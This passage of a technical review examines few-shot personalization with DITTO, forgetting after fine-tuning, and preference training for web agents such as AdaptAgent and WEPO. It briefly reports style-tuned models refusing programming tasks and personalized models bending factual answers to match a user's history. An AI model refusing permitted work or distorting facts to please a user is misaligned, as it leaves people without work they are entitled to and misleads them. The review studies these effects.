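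This is better evidence than the GPT-4 judgments, because the participants were the people whose preferences the model was supposed to learn. The study also used only four demonstrations per person, which is the situation DITTO was designed for. But the demonstrations and the test were all emails, so the study doesn't show whether the training would help with other kinds of tasks.

Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with ordinary preference labels. One of the researchers wrote four short emails to colleagues and students as demonstrations, and also labeled 500 pairs of outputs from Mistral. Training on the 500 pairs with DPO produced worse results than DITTO did with the four emails. Both outputs in a pair usually sounded like a chatbot, so choosing the better one revealed little about how the researcher would have written the email. Pairs generated after Mistral had gone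 through SFT on the four emails were more useful, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 of them.

This comparison involves only one person, who helped develop the method, and 20 test pairs. The explanation is plausible, though, and would apply to any task where the model's own attempts are all poor.

### What a win rate for style measures

Win rates depend on how accurate the judge is. Shaikh and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge by giving it two texts on the same topic, one by the target student and one by another student. It picked the target student's text 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the alternative was a text that GPT-4 had written without examples, it picked the student's text 98.8% of the time. GPT-4 is thus better at telling a student from a chatbot than at telling two students apart, so a method can win many comparisons just by sounding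 less like a chatbot. The user study is consistent with this, since the words that most clearly separated few-shot GPT-4's emails from DITTO's were stock politeness such as "greatly" and "appreciate".

Random mistakes by the judge are less serious than its tendency to mistake similar content for similar style. Random mistakes pull all win rates toward 50%, which only makes real differences look smaller. But two students who take the same side on marijuana will write more similar texts than two who disagree, whatever their style. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), a study of how well language models imitate ordinary people's writing, gives the model a summary of the text it has to write. This keeps the content largely the same in every version, so the comparison can focus on style. The study finds that models still have difficulty imitating an everyday author's style from a few samples.

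A win rate also depends on the opponents. In *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reran DITTO on the same two collections and had GPT-4o compare its outputs with the authors' real texts. A win rate of 50% would have meant that the judge couldn't tell them apart. DITTO reached 25% on the students' texts and only 10% on the news articles, where it had beaten the other methods most clearly. This test was stricter than the original because it used only the authors whom the judge could identify most reliably, but it shows that a method can clearly beat its competitors and still fall far short of the authors' own writing.

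Newer models also usually beat DITTO with only examples in the prompt. In the same study, few-shot GPT-4o won 42.5% of its comparisons with DITTO on the students' texts and 76.5% on the news articles. Few-shot Claude 3 Sonnet won 74% and 86.5%, although Cho and colleagues suspect that some of the news articles were in Claude's training data. These comparisons set large models against a small one, so they don't show that prompting works better than DITTO for a given model.

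Cho and colleagues' method is a version of DITTO that works entirely in the prompt. The model writes an attempt, compares it with the person's real text, and explains how the two differ. The attempt and the explanation then join the examples in the prompt. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the method beat DITTO in 79.5% of comparisons on the students' texts and 91.5% on the news articles. It worked poorly with Mistral 7B, which kept imitating the attempts labeled as bad. DITTO's comparisons between good and bad texts can therefore help without changing the weights, if the model is strong enough to use them.

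None of these measures checks whether a text is true. In one of Shaikh and colleagues' examples, the model had to continue a real news report about two troubled Japanese banks from its opening sentence. DITTO's version includes a quotation from "Finance Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto", who was prime minister at the time. It reads like agency news, and a judge who compares only style has no reason to mark it down. A high win rate for style is therefore weak evidence that DITTO would help on a checkable task, where such mistakes would count.

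### Coding problems after training on a student's writing

Shaikh and colleagues ran one test with checkable answers. They took the model that DITTO had tuned to one randomly chosen student and gave it HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems scored by running the submitted code. The untuned model solved 31% of the problems on its first attempt, and the tuned model solved 13%. They had noticed that tuned models often refused to program, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code."

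This test measures whether the effects of training on emails and blog posts carry over to programming. It doesn't show whether DITTO would make a model better at programming if the demonstrations were programs.

The refusals suggest that the model may still have been able to program. A student asked to write a program in the middle of an essay assignment might say they didn't know how, and a model trained to sound like that student could give the same answer. Measuring how much ability remained would require scoring only the problems the tuned model attempted, or prompting it again after a refusal.

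Shaikh and colleagues avoided the loss by routing each request to one of two models. They showed the untuned model the demonstrations and a new task, and asked it whether the specialized or the general model should do the task. It sent the coding problems to the general model, and the score went back to 31%. DITTO changes only the adapter, so switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly. The experiment therefore tested whether the router could distinguish coding problems from essays, which it could. Routing doesn't help someone who needs both abilities at once, such as a person who wants an email in their own style that explains a calculation correctly.

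Shaikh and colleagues did not report a HumanEval score for a model tuned on the same texts by SFT alone, so the drop may not be specific to DITTO. The result also comes from a single author's texts.

### Why fine-tuning can damage other abilities

Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting, and recent studies disagree about what causes it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning to the source of the training texts. In SFT, other people's texts pull the model toward outputs it would rarely produce. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own recent outputs and forgets much less. Training on samples the model generated at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, but training only on samples from the original model did not.

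DITTO may not have this protection, even though it takes fresh samples in every round, because it uses most of them as examples of what to avoid. In 90% of the pairs, it raises the relative probability of a text the person wrote. Neither study tested whether samples protect a model when they serve mainly as bad examples.

*RL's Razor* (2025) finds that the amount a model forgets depends on how far its outputs on the new task have moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. DITTO only partly limits this distance. Its penalty is weak ($\beta$ is 0.05) and measures distance from the model as it was after SFT, so it doesn't limit what the model forgets during SFT.

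Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from poorly chosen settings. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on chemistry questions, tool use and bar exam questions, and measured nine of its earlier abilities. On tool use, a lower learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by about one percentage point but preserved about nine points on the earlier abilities. On chemistry, choosing settings only for the best new-task score gained 2.2 points on that task but lost 7.1 on the earlier abilities. They could not detect the damage from anything they tracked during training, including the training loss and the size of the weight changes.

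Two points from Joshi and colleagues bear on DITTO's coding result. Most of the loss they found was in tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, while multiple-choice scores held fairly steady. HumanEval requires writing code, so it is the kind of test most likely to suffer. They also warn against choosing settings without testing other abilities. Shaikh and colleagues did this when they chose DITTO's settings only by how well the outputs matched an author's writing. Gentler settings might have kept most of the style and more of the coding ability. But Joshi and colleagues did not test DPO or adapters, and they trained on far more than seven examples.

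### Preference-tuned models outside their training domain

Besides forgetting, a model may learn preferences that transfer poorly to new material. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then had them summarize news articles. With DPO, Llama-3.1-8B beat the human-written summary 89.9% of the time on Reddit posts but only 58.1% of the time on news. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, the figures were 62.6% and 58.8%. The DPO-trained model had apparently learned many features that suit only Reddit summaries.

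Even so, training on Reddit posts made the model much better at summarizing news. It won only 16% of the news comparisons before any tuning, and 36% after SFT on the same Reddit data. The large gap between Reddit and news scores after DPO mostly reflects an exceptional score on Reddit. In a second test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers to engineering questions and tested them on cooking questions, and the gap was close to zero for most methods. A language model judged all the outputs, and it sometimes rewarded engineering-style answers to cooking questions, such as how to roast a turkey. The study shows that learned preferences can carry over to a related writing task, but it includes no test with checkable answers.

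How much users disagree also matters. The losses of up to 20% on reasoning and safety that Dong and colleagues measured in personalized reward models occurred with two datasets in which users disagreed strongly. On a third dataset, of Reddit summaries, users mostly agreed and these scores hardly changed. Personalizing a model may therefore reduce its reasoning and safety more for a person with unusual preferences than for someone with ordinary ones. However, these reward models only score text, and a model that writes it might behave differently.

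### Personalization without retraining

Part of the loss in accuracy seems to come from personalization itself, because it appears even when the model's weights don't change. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a description of the user to questions from three standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. The user's identity had no bearing on the answers, yet accuracy fell by as much as 4.3%. The models tended to mention the user's age, job or mood in their explanations, or to turn factual answers into personal advice. Wang and colleagues had reworded the questions as casual requests that might invite this, so the loss could be smaller on plainly worded questions. Most of the irrelevant references disappeared when the model was asked to consider first whether it needed the description.

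*PrefDisco* (2025) measured accuracy on tasks where the answer also had to suit the user, for example by avoiding calculus for a beginner. Accuracy was 65.2% without personalization, 61.8% when the model knew the user's preferences, and 60.1% when it had to discover them by asking questions. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, since a solution without calculus can be harder to get right. Routing would not help, because the same answer has to be both correct and suited to the user.

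Other mistakes come from treating the user's past as evidence about the world. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes personalized models that answer factual questions to match a user's history even when the truth is different. In a milder example from *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model fine-tuned on user profiles was asked about hazardous incidents and framed its answer around the user's interest in *Barbie* and a Japanese animated series.

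Prompts cause much smaller losses in accuracy than the drop in DITTO's coding score, and retraining doesn't always cause a large loss either. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) edits a model's weights in small, targeted ways to store particular preferences. Scores on general knowledge, school mathematics and simple logical inference stayed about the same afterwards. Editing does less damage, perhaps because storing a few preferences is a more limited change than learning someone's whole writing style.

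## AdaptAgent: the web-navigation study that raised the doubt

DITTO's coding test measured how training on essays affected an unrelated skill. Web navigation could test the method itself, because a person can demonstrate a booking as easily as supply a sample email, and a program can check the result. Verma and colleagues wanted to adapt web agents (models that carry out instructions on websites) to unfamiliar sites from one or two demonstrations. They had company software in mind, because no training set will cover every firm's internal tools. They cited GPO and DITTO as existing few-shot methods but used two others.

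### Predicting the next action

At each step, a web agent receives the instruction, the current page and its earlier actions, and predicts the next action. An action consists of an element on the page, such as a button or a text field, and an operation (click, type or select). Typing and selecting also need a value, such as a date.

For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers to think up tasks on 137 popular websites and record themselves doing them. The 2,350 tasks take 7.3 actions on average, and the average page has 1,135 elements. A predicted step is correct only if both the element and the operation match the recording. The test uses saved pages, so the model gets the correct history at every step, whatever it predicted before. A wrong click at step two therefore doesn't affect step three, but the model still fails the task, because every step has to match.

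This rule makes long tasks hard to complete. If errors were independent, a model that got each step right half the time would complete a seven-step task 0.8% of the time, and one that got each step right 90% of the time would complete it 48% of the time. In *AdaptAgent*, GPT-4o got about half the steps right on new sites and completed 15.8% of the tasks, far more than 0.8%, because tasks differ in length and difficulty. When Verma and colleagues added labels to the elements in the screenshots, GPT-4o completed 57.5% of the tasks with up to three steps, 14.1% of those with four to nine, and 0.6% of longer ones.

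Deng and colleagues tried to make the Mind2Web test accept equivalent elements on the same page, but *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that it still rejects some elements that do exactly the same thing as the recorded one. The test also counts typing immediately as the correct way to fill in a field, whereas the ScribeAgent model clicks on the field first. Mind2Web scores thus partly measure how well a model matches the conventions of the recordings, and a demonstration could raise a model's score just by showing those conventions.

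VisualWebArena largely avoids this problem because it mostly checks final states. Its 910 tasks run on three working websites (a forum, a shop and a classified ads site), where a model can recover from mistakes. Human recordings exist for 233 of the tasks, so Verma and colleagues could also score individual steps on those.

### Adapting through the prompt and through meta-learning

Verma and colleagues used in-context learning for GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. They started from SeeAct, a prompting method that gives the model a screenshot and a list of promising elements. They added one demonstration to the prompt, with the screenshots from a completed task and the element, action and value the person chose at each one. For a new site, the demonstration came from that site, and for a new domain, such as information sites, it came from a site in that domain.

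They could retrain the second model, CogAgent, which has 18 billion parameters and public weights. They used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights that a brief round of fine-tuning can turn into a good model for any new site. Write $\theta$ for the current weights. For website $i$, the inner update fine-tunes a temporary copy on a few training tasks:

$$\theta_i = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

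$L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss. The outer update then measures the copy's loss on other tasks and changes the original weights to reduce it:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \sum_i \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i)$$

Here $\beta$ is a second step size. Since $\theta_i$ depends on $\theta$, the chain rule turns each gradient in the sum into

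$$\bigl(I - \alpha\,\nabla^2 L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta)\bigr)\,\nabla L_i^{\text{test}}(\theta_i)$$

The bracket describes how a change in the starting weights alters the weights after fine-tuning. It contains second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a model with billions of weights. First-order MAML (FOMAML), which Verma and colleagues used, sets these second derivatives to zero. The bracket then becomes the identity matrix $I$, leaving only the copy's gradient on the test tasks.

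A made-up model with one weight shows the difference between FOMAML and full MAML. The weight starts at 0, the training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-4)^2$, the test loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-5)^2$, $\alpha$ is 0.25 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The training gradient at 0 is −4, so the inner update moves a copy of the weight to 1. The test gradient at 1 is also −4. FOMAML applies this gradient to the original weight, which moves from 0 to 0.4. Full MAML first multiplies the gradient by 0.75, so the original weight moves to 0.3. Both methods then discard the copy.

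Verma and colleagues drew four tasks from each of 73 Mind2Web sites, 292 in all. The inner update used two tasks from a site, and the outer update used a third from the same site and one from another site in the same domain. After this training, they fine-tuned CogAgent on two demonstrations from each new site or domain, making one small weight update per recorded action. Two tasks of average length required about 15 updates. They averaged the results over five runs with different demonstrations.

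### Task success

The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed. On familiar sites the meta-learned model got no further demonstrations, because it had already trained on those sites.

| Model and adaptation | Familiar sites | New sites | New domains | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no demonstration | 14.4 | 15.8 | 19.5 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o, one demonstration in the prompt | 19.7 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
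| CogAgent, no web-task training | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| CogAgent, fine-tuned on 292 tasks | 10.4 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 5.1 |
| CogAgent, fine-tuned on all 1,009 tasks | 13.4 | 12.4 | 15.2 | 6.4 |
| CogAgent, meta-learned on 292 tasks, then two demonstrations | 11.9 | 17.0 | 19.7 | 8.5 |

One demonstration helped GPT-4o in every test. The improvement on VisualWebArena, where a model can choose its own steps, suggests that GPT-4o learned more than Mind2Web's recording conventions. On new sites and domains, the meta-learned CogAgent beat the version fine-tuned on about 3.4 times as much data, but it did slightly worse on familiar sites.

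Some of these differences amount to only a few tasks. The new-site test has 142 tasks, so CogAgent's lead of 4.5 percentage points over full fine-tuning is about six tasks. On familiar sites, it trails by fewer than three tasks. The new-domain result is stronger evidence because that test has 694 tasks, so the same 4.5-point lead is about 31 tasks.

Demonstrations after the first added little. With labelled screenshots, GPT-4o completed 15.9% of tasks on new sites with no demonstration, 23.1% with one, 24.6% with three and 25.7% with ten. Verma and colleagues say this comparison used a sample of 30 tasks, so each task is worth 3.3 points, more than the 2.6-point rise from one demonstration to ten. Including screenshots in the demonstration made more difference, as GPT-4o without the labels completed 19.6% of tasks on new sites with one text-only demonstration and 22.5% with one that included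 images.

### Separating meta-learning from the demonstrations

The comparison between the CogAgent models doesn't isolate the effect of meta-learning, because the meta-learned model also had more information about the test sites. In the diagram of the training procedure, only that model adapts to each new site using the two demonstrations. The fine-tuned models were tested directly after training on the Mind2Web training data, without the demonstrations.

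On familiar sites, where no CogAgent model received extra demonstrations, meta-learning beat fine-tuning on the same 292 tasks by 1.5 points. On new sites, where the meta-learned model received two demonstrations, the gap was 6.9 points. The demonstrations alone might account for the larger gap, since one demonstration also helped GPT-4o, which had no meta-learning. Or meta-learning might have made the demonstrations more useful, as intended. Fine-tuning the ordinary CogAgent on the same two demonstrations would have distinguished these explanations, but Verma and colleagues don't report that test.

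AdaptAgent varied the tasks used for meta-learning. When the inner and outer updates used tasks from the same site, CogAgent completed 17.3% of tasks on new sites and 18.2% in new domains. When the outer update used tasks from a different site, the scores were 16.5% and 20.2%. The choice of tasks seems to affect what kind of adaptation the model learns, though the effect is small. One row of these results looks like a copying error, because three of its scores match those of the fully fine-tuned model to two decimal places.

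The size of CogAgent's gain is also uncertain, because its overall score doesn't match its scores by task length. Verma and colleagues report both for the model fine-tuned on 292 tasks and for the meta-learned model. From the first model to the second, success on new sites rises from 36.5% to 43.8% for short tasks and from 9.0% to 10.8% for medium ones, a relative gain of a fifth in each case. It stays below 1% for long tasks. The total should therefore also rise by about a fifth, from 10.1% to roughly 12%, but the published total is 17.0%.

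The breakdown by visual difficulty also implies about 12%, which would put the meta-learned model level with full fine-tuning. Setting aside two tasks per site for adaptation changes the mix of test tasks too little to explain the discrepancy, so either the breakdowns or the overall score is probably wrong. For GPT-4o with labelled screenshots, the same calculation gives between 19% and 21% after one demonstration, instead of the published 23.1%. That is still clearly better than 15.9%, so the evidence for in-context learning is more secure than for meta-learning.

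### Does the doubt about GPO and DITTO follow?

Verma and colleagues doubted GPO and DITTO because they thought methods designed for preferences may not suit "tasks requiring precise action prediction". This is a conjecture, although DITTO would have been fairly easy to test. The researchers already had a model they could retrain, a few demonstrations per site and a way to score the results. They would also have needed CogAgent's own attempts at the recorded steps, to use as the worse half of each preference pair.

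Precision is a reasonable concern for DITTO, since a click can't vary the way an email can. It is less relevant to GPO, which already chooses among fixed options. Deng and colleagues had their models pick page elements in a format much like a survey question, with up to five candidates plus "None".

AdaptAgent's mistaken description of GPO also makes GPO seem more like FOMAML than it is, so FOMAML's success seems more encouraging for GPO than it should. FOMAML updates CogAgent's weights and can train it to read a page in new ways, but GPO leaves the language model's weights unchanged and can use only what the base model's embeddings already contain.

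GPO and FOMAML are both forms of meta-learning, and the *AdaptAgent* results are some evidence that meta-learning works on a checkable task, though the missing comparison and the inconsistent scores weaken it. The results are even weaker evidence about DITTO. Its first stage, brief SFT on a few demonstrations, resembles CogAgent's final adaptation, but DITTO then trains on preference pairs, and neither of Verma and colleagues' methods does. A separate method, WEPO, trains on preference pairs from Mind2Web.

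### Web agents in 2026

The best agent in *AdaptAgent* completed less than 25% of the tasks on either benchmark. Agents have improved greatly since. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reported a success rate of 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, a newer test with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Scores on this test aren't directly comparable with those in *AdaptAgent*, because a human or automated judge decides whether the agent completed the task, and the agent doesn't have to follow a recorded path. But easier scoring can't explain most of the improvement, because SeeAct with GPT-4o, the agent Verma and colleagues started from, scores only 30.7% on the newer test, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard.

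Better base models account for some of the improvement in scores. SeeAct reached 42.3% on Princeton HAL's leaderboard with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o. Agent design improved more slowly at first. When Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced Online-Mind2Web in 2025, they found that many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. Scores also depend on the judge. Steel.dev lists one agent, Navigator, at 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with an automated judge.

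Scores have also risen on VisualWebArena and on WebArena, a related test of agents on working websites. The best score on all 910 VisualWebArena tasks was 58.3% in May 2026, according to Wizwand's *Visual Web Navigation on VWA-910* leaderboard, compared with 23.2% for the best agent in *AdaptAgent*. On WebArena, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a rise from about 14% to 61.7% in roughly eighteen months. GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on a version called WebArena-Verified, and the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) lists 71.6% for the open-weight model Kimi-K3.

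Longer and more complicated tasks are still harder. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), five coding agents failed 633 of 1,500 attempts, but 59% of the failures earned partial credit. Typically the agent had done much of the work but left out the last change, such as saving a record it had filled in. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) had agents gather information from the web and arrange it in documents, spreadsheets and slides. Most of them, including agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, almost never fully succeeded, although newer models may already do better.

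Demonstrations help less when a model can already complete nine tasks in ten. Few-shot adaptation now matters more for private software that models weren't trained on, and for small models that people run on their own machines.

### Adapting web agents from a few examples

Later work supports the finding that demonstrations help, and suggests that they needn't come from the site being tested. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used the 177 tasks that the original Mind2Web sets aside for new websites, with demonstrations drawn at random from other sites. Performance improved with more demonstrations. This agrees with GPT-4o's gain of 4.5 points in new domains, where most test tasks were on different sites from the demonstration. Some of the benefit probably comes from learning how to approach web tasks in general, or what answer format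 the test requires.

Small models gain less from examples in the prompt. Ishmam, Pham-Dinh and Marino (2026), in *Don't Retrain, Remix*, compared several ways of adapting Qwen-3.5 4B and Llama-3.1 8B. They used two tests, TimeWarp and WebArena-Lite-v2. TimeWarp has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web. WebArena-Lite-v2 is a smaller version of WebArena. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

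| Adaptation | Qwen, TimeWarp | Llama, TimeWarp | Qwen, WebArena-Lite-v2 | Llama, WebArena-Lite-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 7.5 | 21.9 | 6.3 |
| Prompt examples from other sites | 25.4 | 7.1 | 24.9 | 5.0 |
| Prompt examples that include the test site | 27.9 | 9.2 | 28.8 | 7.1 |
| SFT on the test site's training set | 33.8 | 15.8 | 37.2 | 22.3 |
| WebMix, no training on the test site | 33.8 | 15.8 | 34.4 | 16.7 |

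Qwen gained five to seven points from prompts that included examples from the test site, about as much as GPT-4o did in *AdaptAgent*. Llama gained less than two points. SFT helped both models much more, but it used a whole set of demonstrations from the site, so these results don't show which method makes better use of one or two.

WebMix, Ishmam and colleagues' own method, reuses what a model has learned on other sites. It first uses SFT to train a separate LoRA adapter for each familiar site. When it meets a new one, the base model attempts a task there and writes a short manual describing the site. A small network reads the manual and decides how much of each adapter to use. If it gives adapter $k$ the weight $c_k$, the combined change to the model is

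$$\Delta W = \sum_k c_k\,\Delta W_k$$

where the weights add up to one. The adapters themselves stay fixed, so the new site requires no further training.

Like GPO, and unlike FOMAML, WebMix uses a small network that learns from many groups of data and then handles a new one without retraining. But the output of WebMix's network changes the language model's behaviour, while GPO's is only a prediction. Ishmam and colleagues say WebMix uses no demonstrations from the new site, but in the tests above, the manual's writer also sees an outline of the correct procedure for the attempted task, with the answer removed. That is close to having one demonstration. As in *AdaptAgent*, more examples brought no clear benefit. On TimeWarp, Qwen completed 33.8% of tasks when the manual drew on one attempted task, 30.4% with three and 30.8% with five.

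Another result from Ishmam and colleagues bears on DITTO's use of a fixed reference model. They penalized each adapter during training for changing the base model's predictions on the other familiar sites. Removing the penalty lowered Qwen's average success on new TimeWarp sites by more than seven points, and tripling it also hurt performance. DITTO's penalty differs in that it doesn't measure changes on other people's texts. Still, limiting how far a model moves from its starting point evidently helps on checkable web tasks as well as in matching a writer's style.

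Where a program can check the result, developers may not need human demonstrations. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) builds copies of real websites, generates tasks with automatic checks, discards the model's failed attempts, and fine-tunes small models on the successful ones. It used 97 sites, so it isn't a few-shot method. But it treats a model's successful attempts as good examples, whereas DITTO would rank them below the human demonstration.

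## WEPO: preference pairs for choosing the right element on a web page

Liu, Hao and colleagues published *WEPO* in December 2024, a month after *AdaptAgent*. Web Element Preference Optimization trains web agents with DPO, the loss that DITTO uses. They tested it on Mind2Web, one of *AdaptAgent*'s two benchmarks. The better output in each preference pair is the action a person recorded, and the worse one is an action on a different element of the same page. WEPO isn't a few-shot method, but it tests DITTO's basic idea of ranking a demonstration above an alternative, on a task where the model has to pick exactly the right element.

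### How WEPO picks the wrong elements

The code of a web page forms a tree. A button might sit inside a box, the box inside a list, and the list inside the main part of the page. Elements close together in the tree often do similar things, so WEPO looks near the right element for wrong answers that a model could easily confuse with it.

For each recorded step, the training program first shortens the page using cleaning rules like those of Deng and colleagues, which remove about half of an average page's elements. It then keeps 50 candidates, including the correct element. It measures how far each of the others is from the correct element by counting the levels from each of the two up to the smallest part of the page that contains both, then adding the two counts. The three closest candidates become the wrong answers.

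In an invented example, the instruction is to book the 9 a.m. flight. The page lists two flights, each in its own box with a "Select" button and a "Details" link. A toolbar above the list has a "Sort" menu, and the page header has a "Sign in" link. The correct element is the 9 a.m. flight's "Select" button.

| Other element | Smallest part containing both | Steps up from the correct button | Steps up from the other element | Distance |
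|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Details", 9 a.m. flight | The flight's box | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Select", noon flight | The list | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "Details", noon flight | The list | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| "Sort" | The main part of the page | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| "Sign in" | The whole page | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The first three elements each form a preference pair with the correct button. "Sign in" appears in no pair, so it loses probability only as a side effect.

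### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

The table shows the percentage of steps on which each model chose both the element and the operation in the recording.

| Model and training | New tasks | New websites | New domains | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 56.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 | 55.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, WEPO | 66.1 | 60.0 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| Mistral-7B, WEPO | 62.1 | 56.7 | 59.8 | 59.5 |
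| Gemma-2B, WEPO | 47.9 | 43.7 | 53.5 | 48.4 |
| CogAgent | 62.3 | 54.0 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| WebAgent | 57.8 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 49.7 |

With Llama-3-8B as the base model for both, WEPO beats SFT by 8.4 percentage points. On new websites the gap is about a hundred steps, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues didn't run SFT on Mistral or Gemma.

WEPO's best model also beats CogAgent by 5.3 points and WebAgent by 13.8, but these comparisons involve different base models. CogAgent works from screenshots, and WebAgent combines a 3-billion-parameter model with a 540-billion-parameter one. Llama with SFT alone beats WebAgent by 5.4 points, so more than a third of WEPO's lead over WebAgent does not come from preference pairs.

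Even the SFT comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the preference pairs, because the SFT model used Mind2Web's multiple-choice prompts, while WEPO has its own prompt with step-by-step instructions and a numbered page. This difference may account for some of the 8.4 points. WEPO also raised the score for the operation, which includes any typed text, from 65.8 to 76.1. That is a surprisingly large gain for pairs that mostly teach the model which element to choose.

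A second experiment kept WEPO's prompt and varied only the number of wrong elements and how they were chosen. With one wrong element per step, Llama got 57.7% of steps right, and with three it got 63.5%. When the program picked wrong elements at random instead of by distance, the scores were 56.6% with one, 61.1% with three and 62.4% with five. Accuracy rose with more wrong elements, and nearby elements helped more than random ones. But every extra pair also trains the model on the correct action once more, so part of the improvement could come from longer training. Running SFT with WEPO's prompt and the same number of updates would separate the effect of the comparisons from that of longer training.

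Liu and colleagues don't report success on whole tasks because, they say, it rises linearly with success on steps. But one wrong step fails the task, so the relationship isn't linear. If errors were independent, WEPO's gain over SFT would raise success on a seven-step task only from 1.5% to 4.2%.

Some of the remaining errors come from the ranking model that chooses the 50 candidates during testing. It misses the correct element on about 13% of pages, which preference training can't fix. When Liu and colleagues cut the list to ten candidates and made sure it included the correct one, the WEPO model got 87% of steps right. A model trained on preference pairs can evidently be accurate when it has few enough candidates to choose from.

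### How WEPO differs from DITTO

WEPO uses far more data than DITTO. Mind2Web's training set has 1,009 recorded tasks with about 7,400 steps, which makes roughly 20,000 pairs at three per step. DITTO makes about 960 pairs from seven texts. Seven recorded web tasks would give WEPO only about 150 pairs, and Liu and colleagues report no run that small.

DITTO and WEPO also differ in where they get their worse outputs. DITTO uses the model's own samples without checking them. WEPO uses elements other than the one the person chose, which are sure to be wrong only if a single element is right at each step. Liu and colleagues point out that this isn't always the case, since someone looking for pictures of apples can type "apple" and then open the image search, or open the image search first.

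The equivalent elements that *ScribeAgent* reports in Mind2Web could cause a similar problem, because they are deeper in the page's tree than the recorded ones. A text label inside the correct button is only one step from the button, so distance-based sampling could pick the label and train the model not to click it. Liu and colleagues report that human evaluators found the sampled elements almost entirely unrelated to the correct one, which suggests that such cases are rare.

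WEPO's wrong elements also aren't necessarily ones the model would have chosen. If the model in the example kept clicking "Sign in", no pair would correct this directly, whereas DITTO's samples would include that mistake.

WEPO is therefore good evidence that DPO can make a model better at choosing exact actions, which weakens Verma and colleagues' argument that preference methods may be too imprecise for web tasks. It doesn't show whether a model can learn from a handful of demonstrations, or whether a model's unchecked samples can serve as the worse outputs.

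### Pairs made from the model's own mistakes

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) is closer to DITTO. Like DITTO, it starts with SFT, keeps a fixed reference model, and takes fresh samples from the current model in each of five rounds. At every recorded step, the model proposes four actions. Agentic-DPO discards any that match the recorded action and pairs the recorded action with the most probable of the rest, so unlike DITTO, it never treats a copy of the right answer as a mistake.

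On Mind2Web, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with WEPO got 64.4% of steps right, compared with 45.6% for plain SFT. Some of that gain came from showing the model each action in several formats, which alone raised SFT to 52.4%. The remaining 12 points are the better estimate of what the preference pairs contributed. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the corresponding gain was 8.4 points, but results varied by 9 points between runs.

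The preference pairs may not account for all of the 12-point gain. Chen and Yuille keep an SFT term in the loss during the five rounds, and they calculate that its gradient is initially about ten times as large as the preference term's. Their SFT baseline appears to be the model before these rounds, so it also had less training on the recorded actions. The study used 7,362 recorded steps from Mind2Web, so it doesn't show whether preference pairs would help with only a few examples.

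Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileIPL*, trained a phone agent on comparisons between its own reasoning steps, which they scored by how closely the resulting action matched the recorded one. They used the model's correct samples as the preferred outputs, and the recorded action only when every sample was wrong. After one round the agent got 65.4% of steps right, compared with 60.4% for SFT. Ordinary DPO on the whole output reached 60.3%, so preference training doesn't always beat SFT. With a fifth of the data and two rounds, their method scored 60.6%, about the same as SFT on all the data.

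The benefits can also be small on tasks that the agent has to complete itself. Luo, Cobbley and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents*, paired recorded answers with a small model's own attempts, after GPT-4o had picked out the poor ones. On OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks, success rose from 6.9% to 9.2% with a 15-step limit, but only from 8.8% to 9.0% with a 50-step limit. Hardware failures affected some of the longer runs, and the study has no SFT comparison.

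### Rewarding clicks by distance

WEPO treats every element except the recorded one as equally wrong. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LPO*, instead give partial credit for clicking close to the right place. Their Location Preference Optimization trains the model with GRPO, and its main reward for a click is

$$r = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d}{1000}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance in pixels from the correct point, on a screen whose longer side is 1,000 pixels. The reward is zero if the model chooses the wrong type of action. LPO multiplies it by a second score that favours visually detailed parts of the screen over blank ones.

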